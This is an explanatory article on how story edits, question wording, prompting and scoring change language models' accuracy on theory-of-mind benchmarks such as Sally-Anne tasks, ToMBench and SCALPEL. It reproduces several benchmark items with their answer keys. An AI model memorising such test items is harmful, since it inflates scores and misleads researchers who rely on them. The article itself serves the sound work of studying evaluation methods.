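# How Story Content and Framing Change Language Models' Scores on Social-Reasoning Benchmarks

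## Social-reasoning benchmarks and the parts of a test item

Social-reasoning benchmarks test whether a language model can work out what people know, want, feel or will do, and use that to judge their conduct. Most consist of short stories with questions and an answer key, and researchers report the share of questions a model answers correctly. Changing a story's topic or wording, the question after it, or the instructions around it can shift that share by tens of percentage points. The interpretation of a shift depends on which part changed.

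### Theory of mind and the two false-belief tasks

Most of these tests target theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and emotions to others and to make predictions from them. This ability is hard to test because beliefs are usually true. If Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, and it is, a child who points to the basket may be thinking about Sally's belief or only about where the marble is. Psychologists addressed this problem in the 1980s with the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false, and the reader must answer according to the character's belief.

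One form of social-reasoning test is the unexpected-transfer task, better known as the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) lists two further questions that go with the story, which ask where the marble is now and where it was at the start. A child who gets these wrong has lost track of the marble, so the examiner can learn little from the child's answer about Sally. A harder variant asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. Researchers call this a second-order question because it nests one person's belief inside another's. The original question about Sally is first-order.

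*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) describes a version of the unexpected-contents task, or Smarties task, in which a crayon box holds Smarties, a brand of sweets. The participant knows what is in the box and has to say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. The correct answer is crayons. Children can explicitly reason this way by about the age of four.

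When a program passes the task, it is less safe to conclude that it has the ability. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note that people who say a model "has" theory of mind may mean either that its answers match people's answers or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching the dot after seeing its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself. A benchmark score is likewise direct evidence only about a model's answers. Evidence about how the model reaches them has to come from elsewhere, such as how the answers change when the test is changed.

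### The main benchmarks

ToMi, from 2019, is the closest to the psychologists' original tests. A program generated its roughly 1,000 stories from templates. In one, Chloe moves the boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson has left the hall. The questions cover memory, reality, and first- and second-order beliefs. Social IQa, from the same year, is much broader, with about 38,000 crowd-written questions about people's motives, their reactions and what happens next.

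Later benchmarks moved away from stories about marbles and boxes. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes BigToM, for which a language model filled in causal templates linking what a character perceives, believes and does, and FANToM, which replaces the narrated story with a conversation whose participants do not all have the same information. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 multiple-choice questions, written by hand in Chinese with English translations and mostly drawn from eight tasks used in psychology. In *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), each story is two sentences long and is followed by three questions about what a character is aware of, what that character will do next and whether the behaviour was reasonable. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these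 benchmarks, uses 895 ToMBench stories and has models write out and label what each character believes instead of picking an answer.

### One item taken apart

An item is one scored unit of a benchmark, made up of a story, a question and an answer key. The tasks in Kosinski (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, are good examples. The classic stories were probably in the models' training text, so research assistants wrote forty new ones of two kinds, twenty of each.

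In one test item, a woman named Anna finds a container in the freezer that she has never seen before. It holds ice cream and no jam, but its label reads "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) follows the story with the sentence "She loves eating ____" and two options for the blank, ice cream and jam.

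The right answer is jam. Anna has only the label to go on, so she believes the contents are jam. She is delighted by what she thinks she has found, so she must love jam. The question asks about her taste without mentioning belief, but answering it requires first inferring her false belief.

A researcher can change any of five things in a test item without changing the other four. One is the story, whose people and objects can change while its logic stays the same. Shapira and colleagues print two versions of the same puzzle side by side, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and the other about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The number of times each word occurs can also matter, since a model might favour the word that appears more often. Kosinski therefore had the stories mention the true contents and the label equally often.

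The question in a test item can be worded in different ways to test the same belief. The indirect "loves eating" wording comes from the first version of the study, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which also asked more directly what the character believes. The concern was that the word "believes" might hint at the answer, because a story rarely mentions a belief unless something is wrong with it. In a related story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after the direct wording and 82% after the indirect one. In the later version of the study, the character phones a friend to report what she has found.

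Some items then list answer options. Kosinski offered none and let the model continue the text. Pi and colleagues offered two, so guessing is right 50% of the time on average. Chen, Wu and colleagues offered up to four in ToMBench. Because models can favour a particular letter, they shuffled the options five times for every model except GPT-4 and kept the most common answer.

The surrounding prompt is everything else the model receives. Kosinski began the prompt with a short instruction to complete the story for models built to answer questions, and left it out for models built to continue text. Pi and colleagues put an unrelated question in the same format before Anna's story. Other prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Sampling settings also belong here, although they are not text. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Kosinski set it to 0 in the main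 runs, which makes answers nearly repeatable. Pi and colleagues set it to 1 and drew twenty answers per item to estimate how often a model goes wrong.

The last part of a test item is the scorer, the person or program that compares the answer with the key. Pi and colleagues accepted only an exact match. Kosinski used a script to check the first word, then manually reviewed answers that did not match. The review accepted "colorful, vibrant leaflets" for the key "leaflets". It rejected "valuable evidence" because the answer had to be either bullets or pills, though the phrase was not plainly wrong as a description of what a detective expects to find. Another language model judges the answers in the free-form part of OmniToM.

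The scoring rule also determines how many prompts make up an item. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all sixteen prompts correctly across eight versions of its story. Scoring each prompt separately would give a higher figure for the same answers.

### Content type and context framing

Some changes, such as a change of content type, do not belong to any single part of an item. Content type covers both the everyday situation an item describes and the kind of mental state it tests. Anna's item is about mislabelled food, and it tests reasoning about a desire by way of a belief. Benchmarks sort their content by situation or by mental state. SimpleToM has ten situations, including groceries with hidden defects, second-hand goods and locked phones. ToMBench groups its content by mental state, such as emotion, intention and knowledge.

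Context framing is how the same underlying problem is presented: who speaks, what cover story surrounds it, how the choice is worded. Anna could tell the story herself. A user could present it as a question about a flatmate, or the prompt could announce a psychology test. The container, the label and the right answer would stay as they were. (OmniToM has a "context" label of its own with a narrower meaning, which marks whether deception, a change over time or a hypothetical is involved.)

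Content and framing are easier to define separately than to change separately when rewriting a story. Moving the puzzle from a freezer to a company's headquarters changes the topic, and probably the tone and vocabulary too. If accuracy then drops, researchers can't tell which change caused it. They can avoid this problem with a minimal pair, two items that differ in only one feature, so that a difference in accuracy can be traced to that feature.

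### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Ullman changed stories of this type slightly by making the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, regardless of the label, so if she is delighted, it is because she loves ice cream. Adding one word changes the correct answer from "jam" to "ice cream". This is an answer-changing edit, a small edit to the facts that makes a different answer correct.

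Pi and colleagues then replaced "transparent" with "see-through" in the transparent version. Anna's situation is the same and the right answer is still ice cream, so this is an answer-preserving change.

Failures on the two kinds of edit indicate different problems. A model that answers correctly when the container is "transparent" but wrongly when it is "see-through" is inconsistent, because the change of wording makes no difference to what Anna can see. A model that answers "jam" for both the ordinary container and the transparent one may be giving the answer to a familiar story in which the label always misleads. It may also simply have failed to infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent container. The wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

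Answer-changing edits also detect models that treat every character as mistaken. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false-belief stories, so Kosinski gave each task three controls in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the container stories, the character looks inside, the label is correct, or somebody trustworthy tells her what the container holds.

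Reversing a story is a common edit that fits the scheme less neatly. Kosinski also ran every story with the contents and label swapped, so that jam is labeled "ice cream". This is by definition an answer-changing edit because the correct word changes, but the reasoning stays the same. A model that fails only the reversed story may just favor one of the two words.

### The score as a weighted mean

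A benchmark reduces all its items to one number. Suppose it has N items, of which n_c are of type c, and a model answers k_c of those correctly. The score is the total number of correct answers divided by N. Grouped by type, that becomes

S = Σ w_c p_c

where w_c = n_c / N is the share of items of type c, and p_c = k_c / n_c is the model's accuracy on them. The shares add up to 1, and together they make up the benchmark's content mix.

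In Kosinski's study, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. There were twenty of each, so its overall score was 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%, the figure in the study's abstract. With thirty contents tasks and ten transfer tasks, the same model would have scored 82.5% at the same accuracies. With ten contents tasks and thirty transfer tasks, it would have scored 67.5%.

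The model determines p_c, while the benchmark's design determines w_c. Sometimes a type's share depends on how many questions each story has rather than on a decision about how much that type should count. ToMBench has a hundred false-belief stories with six questions each and a hundred persuasion stories with one question each. False belief therefore accounts for 600 of the 2,470 questions in the eight tasks, or 24%, and persuasion for 4%. The published average instead gives each task an equal weight of 12.5%, regardless of its number of questions.

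The choice of weighting hardly changes the human participants' average, which is 85.4% with equal weights and would be 85.5% if every question counted the same. It matters more for a model with uneven scores. A model that scored 90% on false belief and 60% on everything else would average about 64% by the published method and 67% if every question counted the same.

In SimpleToM, the three question types have equal shares of the total because every story comes with all three. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged valid in every respect, so the share of each of the ten situations depends on how many of its stories were kept.

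## Small edits to false-belief stories

### GPT-3.5 and the first eight edits

In February 2023 Kosinski posted the first version of the false-belief study, in which GPT-3.5 passed both classic tasks. Ullman replied later that month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which takes one of Kosinski's stories for each task and edits it in four ways.

In the unexpected-contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the unexpected-transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Before the edits, GPT-3.5 answered both correctly, giving a probability of 99% to Sam believing the bag holds chocolate and 98% to John thinking the cat is in the basket. Each edit makes the old answer wrong, usually by giving the character a way to find out the truth. The table shows the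 probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the old answer.

| Edit | Question about what the character believes | Question about what Sam loves eating, or where the character will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
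| The cat is put on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The figures for the belief question were almost the same as before the edits. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer to the original story, even when Sam had written the misleading label herself. Ullman also added hints, having John look carefully around the room in one version and leaving the cat's tail sticking out of the box in another, but they did not help much.

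GPT-3.5 favoured the right answer in only one cell of the table. Asked what Sam loves eating after finding the transparent bag, it gave popcorn a probability of 58%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which led the model to favour chocolate at 53%.

Ullman argues that a few odd failures can outweigh a long run of successes, and compares the model to a machine that someone says has learned to multiply. If the machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, averaging the results to "over 99%" would be a mistake, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy problems. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but eight edits to two stories make a very small sample, and we would need to test more stories and more models to learn how common such failures are.

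### GPT-4 on edited stories

Kosinski revised the tasks in June and November 2023 after comments from reviewers, removing possible confounds and adding the true-belief controls. The models' scores fell as a result. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the revised tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, matching the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

Those controls are also small edits, and GPT-4 handled most of them well. In one, Sam opens the popcorn bag and looks inside before reading the label. Kosinski sampled 1,000 continuations of the sentence in which Sam phones a friend about the bag. GPT-4 wrote the correct answer, "popcorn", in 88.5% of them and "chocolate" in 11.5%. When the label was correct, or a cousin had told Sam to ignore it, GPT-4 wrote "popcorn" more than 99% of the time.

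GPT-4 did much worse on Ullman's edits. Shapira and colleagues applied these edits to all of Kosinski's stories, writing up to four versions of each, which produced 110 unexpected-contents questions and 73 unexpected-transfer questions. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with multiple-choice answers. On unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, both models were right only 18.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two objects.

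This contrasts with Kosinski's control, even though Sam can see the popcorn in both stories. The control states that she looks inside, while the transparent container leaves the model to infer that she sees what is there.

On the unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4's accuracy depended almost entirely on the edit:

| Version of the story | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
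| The question is about the other person | 68.8% |
| Transparent containers | 0% |
| "On" in place of "in" | 0% |

The 97.5% is far above the 60% of transfer tasks that GPT-4 solved in Kosinski's study, but the two studies used different scoring methods. Shapira and colleagues scored each belief question individually and reported results for the edited stories separately. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model also got all its controls right. The versions of GPT-4 were also three months apart.

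An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on the two edits that GPT-4 failed completely. Shapira and colleagues measured its scores at 66.7% on transparent containers and 71.4% on the change from "in" to "on". These scores are not far above guessing, so they are weak evidence that the older model understood the stories. GPT-4 scored 0% on both edits, which a model can only do by consistently choosing the wrong answer, yet it got nearly every unedited story right.

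Removing a sentence can cause the same kind of error. In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. The story omits the usual sentence in which Natalie leaves the room, so she is there when Michal moves the ring. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A and explained that she "did not witness" the move.

### Ten classes of edit

The early tests covered OpenAI's models and Ullman's list of edits. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models and edits. They wrote seven new base scenarios, some with a mislabelled container and some with an object that moves while the character is away, and edited each by hand in up to ten ways. Five of the edit types come from Ullman and five are new. Not every edit fits every scenario, so there are 68 stories. Each has sixteen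 questions built on Kosinski's template, for a total of 1,088 questions.

Six open models from 2023 and 2024, which anyone can download, answered the questions: Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B from Meta, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Each model answered under two kinds of prompt, one with a direct request for the answer and one with instructions to write down the character's current belief after every sentence of the story and only then answer.

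The next table gives the six models' average accuracy on the false-belief questions, with the edits ordered by accuracy under direct prompting.

| Class of edit | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| No edit | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant detail added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The object changes by itself, as when green mangoes ripen | 55.7% | 43.6% |
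| The character relies on what has always been true before | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character works out the contents from someone's feelings or tastes | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| A known trickster describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character cannot read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" in place of "in", or a similar change of preposition | 32.9% | 24.2% |

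The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. Adding irrelevant detail, the listed change that most clearly preserves the correct answer, lowered the models' accuracy by only half a point on average under direct prompting. One such addition was a sentence about some truffles and museum artefacts next to a bottle. Replacing "in" with "on", which changes what the character can see, lowered accuracy by 34 points, halving it.

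Some of the harder classes also need more reasoning than the original story. In one of Nickel and colleagues' examples, Esther finds a gift box with a card from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. She has told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, but the box holds licorice. The model has to combine the card with Esther's earlier remark to conclude that she expects truffles. A wrong answer here might reflect the longer chain of inference rather than a special weakness with edited stories, though that explanation is less plausible for the transparent container.

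Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Llama 3 answered every unedited false-belief question correctly under direct prompting, but scored 20% with changed prepositions and 25% with unreadable labels. Mixtral fell from 92.9% on unedited stories to 7.1% on stories with transparent containers, while Vicuna rose from 27.3% to 69.2% and Yi scored 42.9% on both.

Under direct prompting, accuracy dropped steeply for only four of the six models, although Nickel and colleagues describe a steep drop for all six. Vicuna and Yi did slightly better on the full set of false-belief questions than on the unedited ones, because they had done badly on the unedited ones. Their accuracy could not fall much further, and an edit that reverses the correct answer may turn a model's usual mistake into a right answer.

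These percentages are based on few questions. Only two of the sixteen questions on each story test the false belief, so a model's score covers at most fourteen questions for unedited stories and at most eight for unreadable labels. With eight questions, each answer is worth 12.5 points. The other questions are mostly easier controls, such as what is really in the container. When all sixteen are counted, the gap between the unedited stories and the whole set shrinks to between 4 and 11 points under direct prompting, depending on the model. The same answers can therefore show a large drop or a modest one, depending on which questions are counted.

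### What step-by-step prompting changed

When the models had to track the character's belief sentence by sentence, their average accuracy on unedited stories rose from 67.2% to 89.6%. The largest gain, 25 points, was on stories with a known trickster. The models also became better at ignoring irrelevant detail, and they made smaller gains on transparent containers, late labels and questions about another character.

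Accuracy fell in four classes. It dropped by about 12 points when the object changed by itself and when the character had to draw a conclusion from someone's feelings or tastes, and by 8 or 9 points for unreadable labels and changed prepositions, which were already the two hardest classes. Gains in other classes slightly outweighed these losses, so average accuracy across all the false-belief questions rose only from 49.9% to 53.8%.

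Step-by-step prompting raised the models' scores on the classic stories but widened the gap between those stories and the hardest edits. The difference between unedited stories and those with changed prepositions grew from 34 points to 65. All six models, including Vicuna and Yi, now did worse on the full set than on the unedited stories. No model scored above 50% on all ten classes under either prompt, so none met Nickel and colleagues' threshold for a "robust" theory of mind. That threshold is low for questions with two possible answers, since random guessing would get about half of them right.

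The prompt in this study imposed a rigid format, with one worked example and a belief to fill in after each sentence. Nickel and colleagues excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, because they could not control the form of that reasoning. The results therefore apply to older models prompted to work in steps and may not carry over to models with that training.

### Reasoning models

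Models with that training are usually called reasoning models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four from the 2025 generation: OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with thinking turned off, which gives a rough comparison of the same model with and without the extra reasoning.

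The classic tests had become too easy to separate these models. On three first-order Sally-Anne stories and three second-order ones, every model got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which scored 67% on the second-order stories. Results were nearly as high on the Strange Stories test, which asks why a character said something that is not literally true, such as a sarcastic remark or a white lie. GPT-5 made no mistakes, and the lowest score in any category was 67%, by Claude without thinking on double bluffs.

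Ullman's stories had been public since 2023 and could have been in the models' training text, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones that apply the same edits. They report scores for fourteen questions, two on each of seven stories. An answer scored 1 if both the result and the reasoning were correct, 0.5 if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer with a proper explanation, and 0 if the reasoning was wrong.

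The reasoning models had little trouble with ten of the fourteen questions. Those ten cover all four unexpected-contents edits and the transfer story in which one character phones the other. The other four are in groups 2A, where the containers are transparent, and 2B, where the object is on the containers instead of in them. The totals below are sums of the published scores.

| Model | Ten other questions | Four questions in 2A and 2B |
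|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| R1 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5's single point comes from half marks on each of the two questions in 2A. Everything else in those two groups scored zero.

The 2B story has two characters, Adu and Lin, and a room that contains a chest, a suitcase and a flower. Adu leaves the flower on top of the chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin "takes the flower off the chest and puts it on the suitcase" and then goes out too. When Adu gets back, the story includes the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model has to complete the sentence "Adu will look for the flower on the ...".

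The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view when Adu walks in. Claude's reasoning summary went through the events in order, called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. (Ullman's version had John look around the room. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, which makes it less certain that the suitcase is the only reasonable answer.)

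Turning on Claude's thinking raised its score on the ten easier questions from 7 to 10 but did not change its score on the other four. The scoring may understate the benefit. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys and received half marks. They routinely asked this follow-up question of models that do not show their reasoning, and of GPT-5, so only some models had a second chance.

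The pattern is close to what Shapira and colleagues found in 2023. GPT-4 scored 0% on the same two edits to unexpected-transfer stories, and models two years newer scored almost as low. On the unexpected-contents story with a transparent container, GPT-4 scored 18.8%, but the reasoning models got nearly full marks. The new version of that story states that "you can see what is inside", while the 2A story mentions only a transparent bag and an aquarium. One story per edit is too few to separate progress in the models from the effect of this difference in wording.

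The October 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes frontier models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the test format changes slightly. The detailed scores here stop with the models of 2025, so they don't show whether models released in the second half of 2026 would still predict that Adu will go to the chest.

More reasoning can also move errors from one version of a story to another. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Kim, Sclar and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi, which includes both false-belief and true-belief questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, has three settings for how much it reasons:

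| o3-mini setting | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Going from low to high effort raised scores on false-belief stories by 37 points and lowered scores on true-belief stories by 37, so the average did not change. A test with only one kind of story would have shown only the gain or only the loss.

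Not all reasoning models show this trade-off. OpenAI's larger o1 scored between 96% and 98.5% on false beliefs at all three effort settings, and its accuracy on true beliefs rose with effort, though only from 37% to 49%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%).

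## Why small edits produce wrong answers

When the container in Anna's story is transparent, GPT-4 still answers "jam" about four times in five. Researchers have offered four explanations for errors like this, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model matches the story to a familiar one and gives the familiar answer | Accuracy falls as stories move away from the well-known versions, even if the reasoning is no harder |
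| The model misses an everyday inference, such as that Anna recognises what she sees through the plastic | Accuracy rises when the story spells out the inference, but not when it gains some other sentence |
| The edit adds demands on memory or language that are unrelated to theory of mind | People slip on the same stories, and models do badly on equally demanding questions that involve no mental states |
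| The answer key is doubtful | Careful readers disagree with the key, or with each other |

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model matched the story to a familiar one or failed to make an inference, so they have to edit the stories further. The same error may also have more than one cause.

### The SCALPEL experiment

Pi and colleagues designed SCALPEL to find the step at which models go wrong. They took fourteen transparent-container stories and added one phrase at a time, each stating something a human reader would normally infer. They gave each version of each story to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty times, for 280 answers per model and version.

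| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "transparent" container | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| "See-through" in place of "transparent" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| She reads, looks and "recognizes what is inside" | 54.3% | 89.6% |
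| Control: she reads, looks and "recognizes what it says" | not run | 27.1% |
| Control: she reads, looks and "visualizes what is inside" | not run | 55.7% |

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, but GPT-4 did no better when the story explained that anyone could see inside. Saying that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's accuracy, though only to 40.4%. To check whether GPT-4 simply favoured whatever the story mentioned last, Pi and colleagues also had Anna look first and read the label second, and most of the gain remained. Accuracy rose most when the story stated that she recognises the contents.

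That sentence makes the story longer and adds a mental verb, and either change alone might have helped. Two control edits test this. The first keeps the length and the verb, but Anna recognizes "what it says", meaning the label. Accuracy was only 27.1%. In the second, she "visualizes what is inside", which mentions her thoughts and the contents without implying that she knows what the contents are. Accuracy was 55.7%. Length, the word "recognizes" and a general mention of her thoughts therefore can't fully explain the 89.6%. Pi and colleagues added both controls after seeing the main result, so they had not preregistered them, and they ran them only on GPT-4 because the version of GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

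The label control was meant to keep the same distance between the last mention of the label and the question, but "what it says" refers to the label again, and accuracy was 13 points lower than when Anna simply looks. Using "visualizes" gives a fairer comparison. By that comparison, recognition itself accounts for 34 points of the rise, and the other 35 come from looking and from mentioning what is inside.

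The added sentence gives away part of the answer by telling the model that Anna recognises the contents. The model no longer has to infer what she believes, which was the hard part of the test. The sentence doesn't name ice cream, so the model still has to combine what Anna recognised with her delight to conclude what she loves eating. GPT-4's 89.6% is evidence that it could infer a desire from a stated belief, and that it was failing at the earlier step of inferring what Anna knows from what she looks at. A useful further control would be a story in which somebody else recognises the contents while Anna sees only the label. A model that had only learned to link "recognizes what is inside" with the contents would get that story wrong.

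Story matching alone can't explain GPT-4's improvement, because the version it got right is no closer to the well-known stories than the version it got wrong. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. GPT-3.5 still scored close to chance even with the recognition sentence, so it was probably missing other steps as well.

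Another kind of experiment also points to perception as the weak step. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) had models go through a story event by event, write down what the character perceived, propose and weigh guesses about the character's thoughts, and then answer the question with these notes available. The table shows average accuracy on the reworded ToMi stories, with the last column calculated from the published drops.

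| Model | No notes | Full notes | Notes without the perception step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 76.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8% | 74.3% | 54.8% |

Removing the perception step eliminated almost all of the benefit, while removing the weighing of guesses lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points. The lack of a perception step may also be why the step-by-step prompts that Nickel and colleagues used did little for transparent containers. Models had to state the character's belief after each sentence, but not what the character could see.

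### Familiar stories and training data

A comparison by Getachew and Saparov (2025) in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* suggests that familiarity still matters. They built StorySim, a program that writes stories from a specification. The specification lists the characters, the locations and the paths between them, the number of events, and a few events that must happen at set times. The program fills in the rest at random while keeping the story consistent. In a typical story, Bob sees Alice leave for another room, and she later moves again without his knowledge. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is.

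GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on the classic Sally-Anne story, which has five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Getachew and Saparov do not report how many stories they used for this comparison. The gap may also overstate the effect of familiarity, because the random stories, whose characters move between numbered rooms, read less naturally than a story about a toy under a bed.

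Familiarity with the classic stories helps a model answer them, because the familiar answer is correct. If an edit reverses the answer, familiarity can draw the model towards the old, now wrong, answer. Scores on the classic stories therefore probably overstate how well a model tracks beliefs in general, and scores on stories with such edits may understate it.

One source of familiarity is contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the model's training text. But memorised wording can't be the whole explanation. For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic as the published ones, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all got nearly perfect scores on them. On a test of understanding hints, LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items than on the published ones,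 the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

But a newly worded story can still have a familiar plot. A model could learn that when someone leaves and an object moves, the answer is the object's first location, and this rule would work for any number of newly written Sally-Anne stories. Getachew and Saparov checked their own stories against C4, a large collection of web pages often used for training, and found no matching five-word sequences. This result makes copying from C4 unlikely, but the check can't detect a learned plot and doesn't cover other training text.

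An overlearned plot would also explain the low true-belief scores of o1 and o3-mini. All the models that Kim and colleagues tested answered factual questions about the same stories almost perfectly, so o1 and o3-mini had not lost track of the objects. But QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 27.5% on false beliefs and 90% on true ones, so training a model to reason does not always have this effect. The developers have not released the training data that might explain the difference.

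Hu and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call "training away". A company can keep updating a closed model on the examples it fails, including new ones that researchers send it during testing. They compare this to a multiplication program that stores the answer to every problem it gets wrong, so its score keeps rising even though it still only looks up answers. They advise testing models that stay fixed and, ideally, are open, because even a newly written test stops being new once a company has trained on it.

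### What a theory-of-mind test should measure

How much a failure matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching their computation. People use some procedure f to infer the mental states, M, behind someone's observed actions, A. A model uses some procedure f′ to get from A to its own answer, M′. A researcher can ask whether the answers match (M′ = M) or whether the procedures match (f′ = f).

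Most evidence for theory of mind in language models is about the answers they give, while most evidence against it comes from story edits meant to reveal how they reach those answers. Hu and colleagues point out that both can be correct, since a model may match people's answers on the standard stories but reach them in a different way.

Some researchers want theory-of-mind tests to focus on the procedure a model uses to reach its answers, because theory of mind is involved in too much behaviour for any benchmark to list all of it. They say a better test would vary what a character sees, wants and believes, and check that the answers change accordingly, and they give BigToM as an example. This is a reasonable goal, but the evidence still consists of answers, so a researcher has to choose items on which different procedures would give different answers.

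A test item can mismeasure a model's social reasoning in either direction. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens, without considering what Anne believes. A model that can reason about beliefs might also answer incorrectly because something else about the task is difficult. This possibility is the basis of the task-demands reply to claims that models fail at social reasoning.

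### The task-demands reply

An edited story may be longer, involve more people or depend on physical knowledge. Hu and colleagues argue that if a model fails because it cannot interpret the word "transparent", researchers should hesitate to call this a lack of theory of mind. Developmental psychologists have had a similar debate about children, some of whom fail the standard tasks but pass less demanding versions. Ullman, whose edits started the debate about models, is one of Hu's two co-authors.

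People also find the edits harder than the word "trivial" suggests. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of them to 757 people, who failed on half of the edits. People may have stuck to the familiar script, as models seem to, or may not have thought about the physics of transparent containers. Models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu and colleagues note, so whatever made the edits hard for people explains only part of the models' failures.

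The clearest case of a model answering wrongly for a reason unrelated to social reasoning comes from a test of faux pas, remarks that the speaker would not have made with more information. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not make this clear. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could make the inference but usually did not commit to it when asked the original question. LLaMA2-70B had beaten the human participants on that question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was biased towards answering that people did not know things.

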